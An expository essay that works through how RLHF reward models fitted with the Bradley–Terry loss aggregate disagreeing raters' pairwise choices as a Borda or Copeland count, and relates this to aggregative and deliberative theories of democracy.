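# Reward models trained on raw pairwise comparisons as an unstated form of aggregative democracy

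## What are raw pairwise comparisons, and what is aggregative democracy?

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a huge amount of writing. This alone does not make it useful or safe to talk to, so developers tune it further, usually with human judgement. People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers of the kind they picked. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, described it as the primary strategy of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google for making their models more capable and aligning them with human values.

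Raters (many papers say "annotators" or "labelers") make the comparisons, and they often disagree. For example, one rater may want a question about abortion answered with a firm view, while another wants the arguments on both sides. The tuned model will give some answer when a user asks, so some step between the raters' clicks and the finished model must settle the disagreement. Political theorists have long argued about how a group should settle its disagreements, and much of that argument is about whether to count people's preferences as they stand or to have people give each other reasons first and count afterwards.

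### One comparison, from prompt to tuned model

A pairwise comparison starts with a prompt, the text a user might type, such as "Should I lend my brother money?" The developer has the language model write two answers, which can differ because the model draws its text at random from a probability distribution. Suppose answer A recommends a loan with a written agreement and answer B advises against any lending within a family. A rater reads both and picks A. Developers usually give the rater a criterion, such as which answer is more "helpful" or less "biased".

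This episode is recorded as a pairwise comparison, which shows that somebody preferred one of two answers to the same prompt. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, writes it as a triple $(x, y^+, y^-)$, for the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. The triple doesn't record who the rater was, why they chose that answer, or how strongly they preferred it. A rater who deliberated for ten minutes and one who chose at a glance leave identical records if they prefer the same answer. Some developers ask raters to rank several answers instead, but they often split the ranking into pairs before training.

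The developer then fits a reward model, typically a neural network, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The number has no unit, and only the gap between two answers to the same prompt matters. The standard link between that gap and a rater's choice is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption that makes the chance of preferring one answer to another a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

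$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

$r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. If two answers score the same, the formula predicts that raters prefer each with probability 50%. If A scores one point higher than B, it predicts that raters prefer A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 73%. A gap of two points gives 88%. The formula is based on the idea that each answer has an underlying worth, each rater perceives that worth with a random error, and the rater picks whichever answer looks better. When the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the logistic formula.

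To find the scores, the developer minimises the logistic loss, which adds up one term for every comparison in the data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + e^{-\left(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\right)}\Big)$$

A comparison adds about 0.31 to the loss if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and about 1.31 if the chosen answer is one point below. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss, which raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones, most strongly where the scores were most out of line with the choices. The resulting scores are the ones that make the recorded choices most probable, assuming the Bradley–Terry formula is right.

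Suppose there are only two answers, A and B, a share $p$ of the raters prefers A, and the scores can take any value. The average loss is then lowest when $\sigma$ of the score gap equals $p$, that is, when the gap is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A 73% majority gives a gap of about 1, a 60% majority about 0.41, and an even split 0. But a 60–40 split can arise in different ways. A hundred raters may share one opinion and each waver a little, so that any of them would pick A six times in ten. Or sixty may firmly prefer A while forty just as firmly prefer B. If each rater judges the pair once, both groups produce the same expected number of votes for each answer, and so the same scores. In the wavering group, the gap of 0.41 estimates an opinion the raters share. In the divided group, no rater holds that opinion, and the gap instead resolves a disagreement between two camps in favor of the larger one.

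The usual reading of the method allows for raters who waver, but not for raters who disagree with one another. Conitzer and colleagues write that RLHF methods assume a ground-truth reward function, which human preferences reflect "up to noise". Under that assumption, raters are interchangeable and a dissenting choice is a measurement error. Halpern and colleagues point out that when raters inherently disagree, reward modelling goes beyond statistical estimation and "becomes a form of preference aggregation".

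One step remains, and it can turn a modest lead into a rout. The developer tunes the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour. If this tuning reaches its exact optimum, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability before tuning and $\beta$ is a number the developer sets, larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose A and B are the only answers and were equally likely beforehand, and raters split 60–40 for A. With $\beta = 1$ the tuned model gives A 60% of the time, in proportion to the vote. With $\beta = 5$ it gives A 88% of the time, and with $\beta = 10$ it gives A 98% of the time. Forty raters in a hundred preferred B, and hardly any user would ever receive it. Real tuning is never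 this clean, but Halpern and colleagues draw the same lesson about the general case: when $\beta$ is large, small gaps between scores can shift a large amount of probability.

### What "raw" leaves out

Raw comparisons are raters' choices that the developer uses as given, with no discussion, stated reasons or written principle between those choices and the training data. "Raw" describes only the input, so a developer can fit the same kind of reward model to comparisons that are not raw.

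Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, is the best-known case. There the human contribution is a "constitution", a list of written principles. A second language model receives a prompt, some of the principles and two answers labelled A and B, and the probability it assigns to each label becomes a training example for the reward model. The arithmetic after that point is familiar. What has changed is that a written text now does much of the deciding about which answer counts as better, and people can read that text and object to it. This is principle-based feedback. (It only moves the problem of disagreement, since somebody still has to choose the principles, as Conitzer and colleagues observe.)

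A developer could instead collect deliberation-filtered feedback, in which people still do the judging but first reflect on the question or discuss it with others. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, lists discussion before labelling as a possible remedy for unreliable data, alongside weighting raters by their consistency. The discussion there is meant to reduce noise, a much narrower purpose than the one political theorists have given.

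Pairwise comparisons become less raw as the instructions decide more for the rater, because they record less of what the rater prefers. Nearly every rater works under some instruction, even if it is only "pick the more helpful answer." That instruction leaves open what counts as helpful when one answer is more comforting and the other more accurate, so raters have to rely on their own view. A long manual that ranked accuracy above comfort and gave worked examples would settle much of this for them.

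### Counting preferences as they stand

The aggregative view of democracy holds that a collective decision is legitimate when it fairly combines people's preferences as they are. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules for combining those preferences into one decision. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, lists the theory's assumptions. The group of people and the set of options are fixed. Each person starts with a ranking of the options, and the political process doesn't change it. In the standard version, the rankings don't record intensity, so a mild preference counts as much as a strong one. Elster is a critic of the aggregative view, but his list fairly describes how its practitioners set up their problems.

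The cleanest result in its favour comes from May (1952), *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, which considers any number of people and two options, $x$ and $y$. In May's notation, as presented in Hansen's (2009) lecture slides of the same title, $D_i$ is 1 if person $i$ prefers $x$, −1 if they prefer $y$ and 0 if they are indifferent. A group decision function takes the list of everyone's $D_i$ and returns one number, $D$, which is also 1, −1 or 0. Simple majority decision returns 1 when more people prefer $x$, −1 when more prefer $y$, and 0 when equal numbers prefer each.

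May proved that simple majority rule is the only group decision function that meets four conditions. It must always return exactly one result. It must treat people alike, so that if two people swap preferences the result stays the same (anonymity). It must treat the options alike, so that if everyone reverses their preference the result reverses too (neutrality). Finally, if the result is a tie or already favours $x$, and one person moves towards $x$, the result must then favour $x$. Weisstein, in *May's Theorem*, shortens the list to "anonymous, dual, and monotonic", where "dual" means neutral. When ties are allowed, "monotonic" must have May's strict sense, because otherwise a rule that declared every vote a tie would also meet the conditions.

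The proof starts from anonymity, which means that the result can depend only on how many people are in each camp. Suppose the camps are equal. If everyone reverses their preference, the camps stay the same size, so the result cannot change. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie. Now suppose $x$ leads by three. If three of its supporters become indifferent, the result is a tie. If they then return to supporting $x$ one at a time, the first breaks the tie in favour of $x$, and the other two keep $x$ the winner. The same steps work for any lead.

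This can be read as a theorem about democracy because its conditions look like requirements of fairness, and only majority rule satisfies them. Murakami's *Formal Structure of Majority Decision* (1966) calls them conditions for simple majority decision "or, in other words, for direct democracy". Anonymity is the most important morally, since it requires that nobody's preference count for more because of who they are. The inputs are only numbers, so it makes no difference to the result whether a person's $D_i$ came from careful thought, habit or a misprinted leaflet. An aggregative democrat would say that it shouldn't.

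Two options are a special case, however, and a prompt has an unlimited number of possible answers. With three or more options the trouble starts. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that no rule except a dictatorship can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and consistent group ranking, place A above B whenever everybody does, and make the group's ordering of A and B depend only on how individuals order those two. Any workable rule has to give something up, and different rules give up different things. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the consequence with 23 voters:

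| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Instant runoff, which repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices, eliminates C and then elects A over B by 12 votes to 11. The Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, elects C with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. The head-to-head votes form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The ranked pairs method resolves the cycle by ignoring the narrowest win, A's over B, so B wins. The same ballots produce three different winners. The methods can disagree like this only when voters are closely divided. If more than two thirds of them put the same option first, all three methods would choose it.

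The political scientist William Riker built a theory of democracy on results of this kind in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982). He distinguished a populist reading of voting, which he traced to Rousseau, from a liberal one, which he traced to James Madison. On the populist reading, the outcome expresses what the people want, and governments should enact it for that reason. On the liberal reading, voting only lets citizens remove officials. Riker argued that social choice theory makes the populist reading untenable and leaves only the liberal one. If the winner depends on the method of counting, and if people can steer the outcome by controlling the agenda or voting insincerely, then nobody is entitled to call the outcome the will of the people.

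Riker is therefore hard to cite in defense of the claim that pooled preferences express what the public wants. He took preferences as given, as the aggregative view does, but concluded that adding them up tells us less than we suppose. His point applies to reward models with little change. When raters disagree, a statement such as "the raters prefer A" depends partly on the raters and partly on the rule that combined their judgments, such as the logistic loss.

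The best case for the aggregative view rests on equal respect and distrust of the alternative, not on the will of the people. Taking someone's preference as it stands treats them as the authority on what they want and gives their view the same weight as a professor's or a minister's. If preferences have to pass a test before they count, somebody must administer the test. Elster states this objection on behalf of his opponents. They may agree that spiteful preferences are undesirable, but still hold that power-seekers would use any institution that screened out such preferences for their own purposes, and that this would be worse than leaving the preferences alone. There is a good deal of historical support for this argument, including literacy tests for voters.

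### Changing preferences before the count

The deliberative view, also called the transformative view, holds that a legitimate decision requires people to exchange reasons, and that doing so may change their preferences before anyone counts them. Its proponents start from doubts about those preferences, and Elster raises two such doubts.

One doubt is that what people express may differ from what they want, since under many voting rules a person can do better by misreporting their preferences. The other, deeper doubt is that what people really want may be a poor foundation for a collective choice. Elster's example is the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. If we go by the fox's preferences, he loses nothing when we keep the grapes from him. But he thinks them sour only because he was never going to get them, so his preferences hardly justify keeping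 them from him. Similarly, people who have adjusted to a bad situation will report that they are content with it, and a rule that takes their reports as given will leave them there. Preferences can also be distorted by conformity, resistance to novelty or mistakes of fact, as when someone supports a policy only because they wrongly believe it is cheap.

Elster argues that the aggregative view confuses the market with the forum. Nobody needs to question a shopper's taste in jam, because the choice affects only the shopper. But a voter also chooses for other people, who may object if the choice rests on spite or ignorance. He therefore argues that consumer sovereignty does not justify an equivalent sovereignty for citizens. This gives deliberative democrats an answer to the charge of paternalism. The charge assumes that preferences must either be taken as given or censored from above, but people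 can also change their own minds in open discussion.

Elster takes the model of such a discussion from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The input to the decision would be informed preferences that take account of others, instead of the "raw, quite possibly selfish or irrational, preferences that operate in the market". The theory rests on two premises. The first is that it is practically impossible to argue in public that a policy is right just because it benefits oneself, so a speaker has to appeal to the common good. The second is that people who keep appealing to the common good end up caring about it. Elster notes that the second premise is a psychological claim that could be false.

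In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989), the American philosopher Joshua Cohen turned the idea into an account of what makes institutions legitimate. He describes an association whose members justify its terms to one another through "public argument and reasoning among equal citizens" (quoted in Peter, *Deliberative Democracy*). In his ideal procedure, participants are free, in that only the results of their deliberation bind them. They are equal both under the rules and in fact, so that wealth or position does not decide who gets heard. They must give reasons for what they propose, and they aim for consensus. The requirement to give reasons separates Cohen most sharply from the aggregative view. My preference may be reason enough for me to make a proposal, but it is no reason for you to accept it, so I have to find one that you could accept too.

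Elster sympathises with this view but raises many of the serious objections to it himself. Discussion takes time, and the people who stay to the end of a meeting are disproportionately privileged, so demanding a lot of participants could produce a self-appointed elite. Groups can also make their members less reasonable. When people decide in private, their errors may partly cancel out, whereas group-think produces large errors in the same direction. Unanimity may come from conformity, and Elster says he would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it. He also warns that a little discussion may be worse than none if it moves some people, but not others, to act for the common good.

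His most consequential objection is that every discussion has to stop at some point, usually before everyone agrees, and the group then needs a way to count preferences. Transforming preferences can therefore supplement aggregation but "never replace it altogether". Cohen accepts that even under ideal conditions, participants may not find reasons that persuade everyone, and then they vote under some form of majority rule. The two camps are closer than their polemics suggest, since both end with a vote, but they disagree about what has to happen first. Aggregative democrats think a preference has a claim to be counted because a person holds it, while deliberative democrats think it earns that claim, or at least a stronger one, by surviving an exchange of reasons with people who see things differently.

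### Where a reward model fits

Elster's list of assumptions closely matches RLHF on raw comparisons. The participants are a fixed set of people recruited by the developer. The options are given, since the model wrote them. Nobody asks the raters to justify or reconsider their choices, and the data records which answer each rater preferred but not how strongly. A rule then combines the choices into one ranking that applies to everyone. The fit is imperfect in at least one respect, because voters in social choice theory rank every option, while a rater sees only a few pairs out of an unlimited number of possible answers and the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest.

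In Elster's distinction between the market and the forum, these choices also belong to the forum. Raters rarely choose only for themselves, because the tuned model will also answer other people. *Aggregation* uses the term "nosy" for preferences about what others receive, such as the wish that nobody should get instructions for building a bomb, and describes them as ubiquitous in AI systems. By Elster's argument, these are the preferences that most need reasons behind them. Raw comparisons collect them as a market would, through private individual choices.

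May and Riker wrote about rules that people could name and dispute. Voters who use instant runoff know which rule they are using and can campaign for another. The logistic loss came into language-model training as a way to estimate a quantity, and a developer can use it without deciding how to treat a minority. According to Halpern and colleagues, reward modelling settles tradeoffs between competing values while "obscuring the mechanism used to resolve them". Conitzer and colleagues call the result "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". Reward modelling still applies a definite rule, which under idealised conditions is the Borda count. The claim to test is that a reward model fitted to raw comparisons decides between people as the aggregative view of democracy would, by combining their preferences as they stand, without anyone having announced the rule or agreed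 to it.

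## What does a Bradley–Terry reward model compute when raters disagree?

A reward model receives only a prompt and an answer, but a rater's choice can depend on much more. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for any information that affects raters' choices but is not given to the reward model. The obvious example is the rater's identity, which the training record leaves out.

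The definition covers more than differences in who the raters are. Raters may know things that the record omits, such as the date. A developer may also ask for the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others, then pool the two sets, so that the reward model doesn't see which instruction the rater followed. HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic researchers, has this structure. If one rater's impression of an answer shifts at random from one reading to the next, that shift also counts as context the reward model never receives. The definition therefore includes both the wavering rater and the divided population, while the usual reading of RLHF recognises only the first.

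In symbols, $u(y,z)$ is the worth of answer $y$ in hidden context $z$, and $z$ follows some probability distribution. Within any one context the rater picks the answer with the higher worth, or tosses a coin if the two are equal. The data show only the average over contexts:

$$P(y \succ y') = \Pr_z\big[u(y,z) > u(y',z)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr_z\big[u(y,z) = u(y',z)\big]$$

When $z$ stands for the rater, $P(y \succ y')$ is simply the share of raters who prefer $y$, with the undecided split evenly.

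Preference shares from a mixture of people need not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, list among its defining properties that odds multiply along a chain. If raters prefer A to B at odds of 2 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1, the model requires them to prefer A to C at 6 to 1. Three answers produce three observed shares but only two independent score gaps, and the mismatch grows with more answers. The model therefore usually cannot reproduce the shares from a divided population, and the logistic loss determines which compromise the fit produces.

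### The Borda theorem and its proof

Theorem 3.1 of Siththaranjan and colleagues identifies the compromise. The fitted scores put the answers in the same order as their Borda counts. For $n$ answers to one prompt, the Borda count of an answer is its average share of wins,

$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w} P(y \succ w),$$

where the sum runs over all $n$ answers and an answer scores half a win against itself. This is the familiar voting rule in other units. A voter who gives an option two points for a first place among three has ranked it above two others, so adding up points is the same as adding up head-to-head wins. The theorem states that $r(y) > r(y')$ exactly when $\mathrm{BC}(y) > \mathrm{BC}(y')$.

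This result holds under idealised conditions. Each pair of answers must be compared equally often, and the data must be unlimited so that the observed shares equal the true ones. Each answer's score must also be free to take any value independently of the others, whereas a real reward model computes all its scores from one set of network weights.

The proof takes three steps. Start with a single pair and write $d$ for the gap between the scores of $y$ and $w$. The average loss on that pair is

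$$-P(y \succ w)\log\sigma(d) - \big(1-P(y \succ w)\big)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big),$$

and its slope with respect to $d$ works out to $\sigma(d) - P(y \succ w)$, the predicted win rate minus the observed one. Raising $r(y)$ widens the gap to every opponent at once, so the slope of the whole loss with respect to $r(y)$ is proportional to the sum of these differences. At the minimum that slope is zero for every answer:

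$$\sum_{w \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y)-r(w)\big) = \sum_{w \neq y} P(y \succ w)$$

Each answer's average predicted win rate thus equals its average observed win rate. The predictions for individual pairs can all be wrong, as long as the errors cancel for each answer.

Next, add the half-win against itself to both sides and divide by $n$. Since $\sigma(0)$ is one half, the left side becomes the value at $t = r(y)$ of a single function,

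$$f(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w}\sigma\big(t - r(w)\big),$$

and the right side becomes $\mathrm{BC}(y)$. The half-win is a convenience that gives every answer the same list of opponents, so that the same $f$ serves for all of them.

The logistic curve always rises, so $f$ does too. A higher score therefore means a higher $f$, and so a higher Borda count, and vice versa.

The first step depends specifically on the logistic formula. Hamilton and colleagues recount a 1963 result by Bühlmann and Huber that, among models that derive each win probability from the strengths of the two competitors, only Bradley–Terry makes the win totals sufficient, meaning that they contain all the information in the data about the strengths. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, which assumes Gaussian errors, lacks this property, although in practice the two fits are usually very similar. The third step requires only a strictly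 increasing curve. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) drops that requirement and allows the curve to have flat stretches. Two items can then have different scores but the same total of predicted wins, so the paper recommends ranking by Borda count instead of by score.

The loss may also have no minimum. If every rater prefers one answer to all the others, the loss keeps falling as that answer's score rises, so no finite score is best. Lester Ford's 1957 condition rules this out by requiring that, however the answers are divided into two groups, someone has preferred a member of the second to a member of the first. Siththaranjan and colleagues handle the remaining cases by adding a small penalty on large scores. Predicted and observed win rates then no longer match exactly, but the order of the answers stays the same because the penalty term also increases with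 the score.

Unlimited data is the least important of the conditions. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), a paper on ranking AI models by pairwise votes, proves the theorem for a finite number of votes. If every pair receives the same number of votes, the fitted order matches the Borda order of the votes cast. More data only brings those votes closer to the opinion of the whole population. The paper notes that the result may fail when some pairs receive more votes than others. In practice, both uneven vote counts and shared network weights are normal.

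### Three answers and a hundred raters

Suppose a prompt has three candidate answers, A, B and C, and 100 raters each judge all three pairs. Of these raters, 55 rank A above B and B above C, and the other 45 rank B above C and C above A.

All 100 prefer B to C. The same 55 prefer A to B and A to C, so A wins both of its head-to-head votes. That makes it the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. It is also the first choice of an outright majority. But its average win rate is only 0.55. B wins 45% of the time against A and always against C, for an average of 0.725. C wins 45% against A and never against B, for an average of 0.225. (These averages leave out the half-win against itself, which would not change the order.)

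Only gaps between scores matter, so A's score can stay at 0. The scores of B and C, written $b$ and $c$, must then satisfy

$$\sigma(-b) + \sigma(-c) = 1.10, \qquad \sigma(b) + \sigma(b-c) = 1.45,$$

since A wins 0.55 + 0.55 and B wins 0.45 + 1. The equation for C follows from these two. The solution is $b \approx 0.53$ and $c \approx -0.99$. To check, $\sigma(-0.53)$ is about 0.37 and $\sigma(0.99)$ about 0.73, which add up to 1.10, while $\sigma(0.53)$ is about 0.63 and $\sigma(1.52)$ about 0.82, which add up to 1.45.

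| Pair | Raters who chose the first | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

B gets the highest score, and the model predicts that B beats A 63% of the time, though 55% of the raters chose A over B. The prediction for every pair is off by about 18 percentage points, but each answer's average predicted win rate exactly matches its average in the data. More raters of the same kind would not reduce these errors, because the scores already fit the data as well as a Bradley–Terry model can.

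The model scores B above A, against the narrow majority for A, because this gives the lowest loss. With one comparison's worth of each pair, the fitted scores have an expected loss of about 1.71. The lowest loss with A and B tied is about 1.76, and putting A ahead raises it further. Unanimity for B over C pushes those two scores far apart, while the 55–45 vote for A over C keeps C from falling far below A. With only one score per answer, the model cannot fit both results closely and also keep A above B.

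Counting places on the ballots gives the same result. The 55 raters who prefer A to B rank A one place above B, and the 45 who prefer B rank it two places above A, with C in between. The Borda count adds up these places, so B gains 90 points on A and loses 55, finishing 35 ahead.

If the raters had compared only A and B, A would have led by $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.20. Adding comparisons with C, which nobody ranks first, gives B a lead of 0.53 instead. One of Arrow's conditions rules out this kind of influence from a third option. *Aggregation* offers a weaker condition that the Borda count meets. If every voter keeps the same order of two options and the same number of options between them, the winner cannot switch from one of the two to the other. Accepting this substitute depends on whether it is fair to count the answers in between, which in RLHF are supplied by the language model.

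The fit also discards information in the comparisons. Consider a second group of 100 raters: 35 rank the answers A, B, C; 10 rank them A, C, B; 20 rank them B, A, C; and 35 rank them B, C, A. Now 55 raters prefer B to A, which reverses the earlier majority and makes B the Condorcet winner. But the average win rates are again 0.55, 0.725 and 0.225, so the reward model assigns the same scores. A developer could not tell from the scores alone whether the majority backed the top answer or opposed it, but could tell from the comparisons.

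Tuning enlarges the gap, as it did for the 60–40 split. Under the same ideal conditions, the tuned model with $\beta = 1$ gives B about 55% of the time, A about 33% and C about 12%. With $\beta = 5$, it gives B about 93% of the time and gives A, the first choice of 55 raters in 100, less than 7% of the time.

B may still be the right answer, since forty-five raters rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and report the classic complaint that this rewards bland options over distinctive ones. A legislature that had chosen the Borda count to find compromises could defend B as broadly acceptable, but the developer of a reward model has usually made no such choice.

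### An old equation with a new use

The mathematics behind the theorem dates to 1929, when Ernst Zermelo published the model as a way to rate chess players from tournament results. His paper already includes the equation that sets predicted wins equal to observed wins. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the model in 1952, and it is now named after them.

Sports statisticians call the equation the retrodictive criterion and have an argument for it. Hamilton and colleagues attribute the argument to the mathematician Thomas Jech, relying on another writer's summary. It holds that it would be strange to claim, from the results alone, that a team should have expected to win more games than it did. They consider this too hasty, since luck can make a team's record over a short season better or worse than it deserves, but they grant its intuitive appeal. The argument is more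 persuasive for sport than for opinion. A team's unexpected loss to a weak opponent is plausibly bad luck, and averaging over the season is a sensible correction, but luck may play no part when 55 raters choose A over B.

The early work did not face that difficulty. Halpern and colleagues report that Zermelo, Bradley and Terry, Ford, Henry Daniels and Jech all assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. Under that assumption, the competitors have true strengths, head-to-head majorities never conflict with the order of wins, and the ranking estimates the true order of strength.

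Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009) made the link to voting in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, and Halpern and colleagues credit them with the result in nearly its present form. In *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) studied when various ranking methods arrive at the best possible order, given enough comparisons. They found that the Borda count and Bradley–Terry fitting both do so under a "low-noise" condition that is broader than the Bradley–Terry assumption. This was already evidence that the two methods are closely related even when that assumption is false.

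In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues mainly added the interpretation. They cite Rajkumar and Agarwal for similar results and note that the earlier paper did not consider hidden context. With hidden context, the shares $P(y \succ y')$ can come from any mixture of people, instructions and moods, so the theorem describes how RLHF settles disagreement among them. Siththaranjan and colleagues also drew on a known weakness of the Borda count, that people can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example, suppose that 36 of the 55 raters who favour A start choosing C, which they rank last, whenever they see it against B. B's average win rate falls from 0.725 to 0.545, just under A's 0.55, so their favourite gets the top score. Raters would need to know a good deal about the others to attempt this, and probably few do.

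Comparisons pooled without rater identities record only the share of raters who prefer each option in a pair, which limits the voting rules a developer could use. If one rater ranks three options B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if the rankings are A, B, C and C, B, A. But A has no first places in the first case and one in the second, so first choices cannot be counted from such data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that give points for each position in a ranking, only the Borda count and its trivial rescalings can be computed from pairwise shares. Other kinds of rule are still possible. The Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of head-to-head majority votes they win, needs only these shares and would put A first among the original hundred raters. The logistic loss determines which of the available rules is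 applied.

### Learned scores and expected utility

Economists would often compare answers by expected utility instead, the average worth of an answer over all hidden contexts. This average reflects how much each answer matters to each rater, which pairwise comparisons do not record. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned scores still rank answers by expected utility if the hidden context adds random error to each answer's worth, independently and with the same distribution for every answer, and the errors meet a mild condition. An answer with a higher average worth then does at least as well against any third answer, so its Borda count is higher too. These conditions describe raters who share one opinion but whose judgments vary randomly around it, and in that case the conventional view of reward modelling as estimation is sound.

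They then simulated a case where the error varies between answers. The options were numbers $a$ between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was worth $a$ to everybody. An option at 0.8 or above was worth either $2a$ or nothing, with equal probability, depending on a hidden variable. They suggest that the upper range represents options that people find hard to judge, or whose worth depends on something the model cannot observe.

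Expected utility is $a$ on both sides of the break at 0.8, because the average of $2a$ and 0 is $a$, so the option with the highest expected utility is $a = 1$. The Borda count is $a + 0.1$ below the break, so it climbs to almost 0.9. It drops to 0.45 at the break and recovers only to 0.55 at $a = 1$. The option with the highest expected utility therefore ranks about level with the one at $a = 0.45$. This happens because a risky option loses to nearly every safe one half the time, and in the other half its large margin counts for no more than a small one would.

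The scores from ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count and departed from expected utility, as the theorem predicts. Because the options lie on a line and the hidden variable has only two values, the test is better evidence that the fitting procedure works as the mathematics describes than that a chatbot's reward model does. Distributional preference learning, a method introduced in the same paper, fits a range of possible scores to each option instead of a single number. On the same data, it produced wide ranges for options above 0.8, where the hidden variable matters. The single scores had given no sign that those options were contested.

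The learned scores can rank options differently from expected utility even when, in every pair, most raters prefer the option with the higher expected utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with a case much like the one above. Option $a$ is worth 10 to 60% of raters and nothing to the rest, $b$ is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and $c$ is worth 2 to everybody. The expected utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. Majorities agree with that order for every pair, since 60% prefer $a$ to $b$, 60% prefer $a$ to $c$, and 90% prefer $b$ to $c$. The Borda counts are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, so $b$ gets the highest score.

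## Does the Borda result hold for reward models as they are trained in practice?

The Borda theorem assumes equally many comparisons for every pair, unlimited data and a score for each answer that can vary freely. No developer meets all of these conditions. Some violations only change the opponents in the Borda count, while others replace it with a different rule.

### Merging labels by majority vote

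When several raters judge the same pair, a developer can keep every vote or replace the votes with one label for the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments do the second, treating the size of the majority as noise. The observed share for each pair then becomes 1 or 0, and the equation that matched predicted wins to observed wins changes to

$$\sum_{w \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y)-r(w)\big) = \text{the number of answers that } y \text{ beats by majority.}$$

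The rest of the proof is unchanged, so the scores now rank answers by how many majority votes they win, which is the Copeland rule. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves this result.

Of the hundred raters, 55 rank the answers A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. Merging the votes on each pair by majority leaves three records: A beats B, A beats C and B beats C. A has two wins, B one and C none, so A gets the highest score, whereas B gets the highest score when the votes are left unmerged.

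Merging also discards the size of each majority. Because A never loses in the merged data, the training loss keeps falling as A's score rises, and only a penalty on large scores or stopping training early limits that score. The gap between A and B therefore depends on the developer's settings, not on whether 55 or 95 raters preferred A. With only two answers and a 60–40 split, the raw votes give a gap of 0.41, but the merged label gives the same gap as a unanimous vote would, so tuning favours the majority's answer much more strongly.

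Xiao and colleagues prove that when scores can vary freely and every rater ranks all the answers, the merged fit always puts a Condorcet winner first and never ranks an answer below one that every rater likes less. The rule gives little guidance, though, when majority preferences form a cycle. Majorities of the 23 voters in the first section preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Merging their votes would give each answer one win, so all three would get the same score and tuning would not change their relative frequencies.

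### One rater for each pair

Often each pair of answers has only one label and there is nothing to merge, because a second opinion on every pair would double the cost of labelling. Xiao and colleagues build their main result on this. They ask why RLHF works well if the Borda count can pass over a Condorcet winner, and answer that under realistic labelling the Borda count doesn't do so. They assume that exactly one rater compares each pair of distinct answers to a prompt. Different raters may judge different pairs, and even a single rater's choices may be cyclic.

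Under this assumption, they prove that a reward model with free scores gives the highest score to any answer that beats all the others in the recorded comparisons. They also prove that if the recorded comparisons form a consistent ranking, the scores reproduce it.

This follows from the Borda theorem, though it seems to contradict it. With one vote per pair, each observed share is 1 or 0, so an answer's average share of wins is its number of wins divided by its number of opponents. The Borda count and the Copeland rule are then the same rule. The shares in Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem describe a population of raters, whereas the "majority" for each pair in Xiao and colleagues' result is the one person who happened to judge it.

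In the example, suppose a developer draws three raters at random from the hundred and gives each a different pair. Everybody prefers B to C, so B is certain to win that comparison. A has a 55% chance of beating B and an independent 55% chance of beating C, so it wins both comparisons and gets the top score about 30% of the time. B wins both of its comparisons and gets the top score 45% of the time. In the remaining 25%, the votes form a cycle and all three answers tie. The reward model fits the recorded votes in every case, but it usually fails to rank A, the population's Condorcet winner, first.

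If one rater judges all three pairs instead, the scores match that rater's ranking, and A comes first 55% of the time. For that prompt, the rule amounts to picking a rater at random and adopting their ranking.

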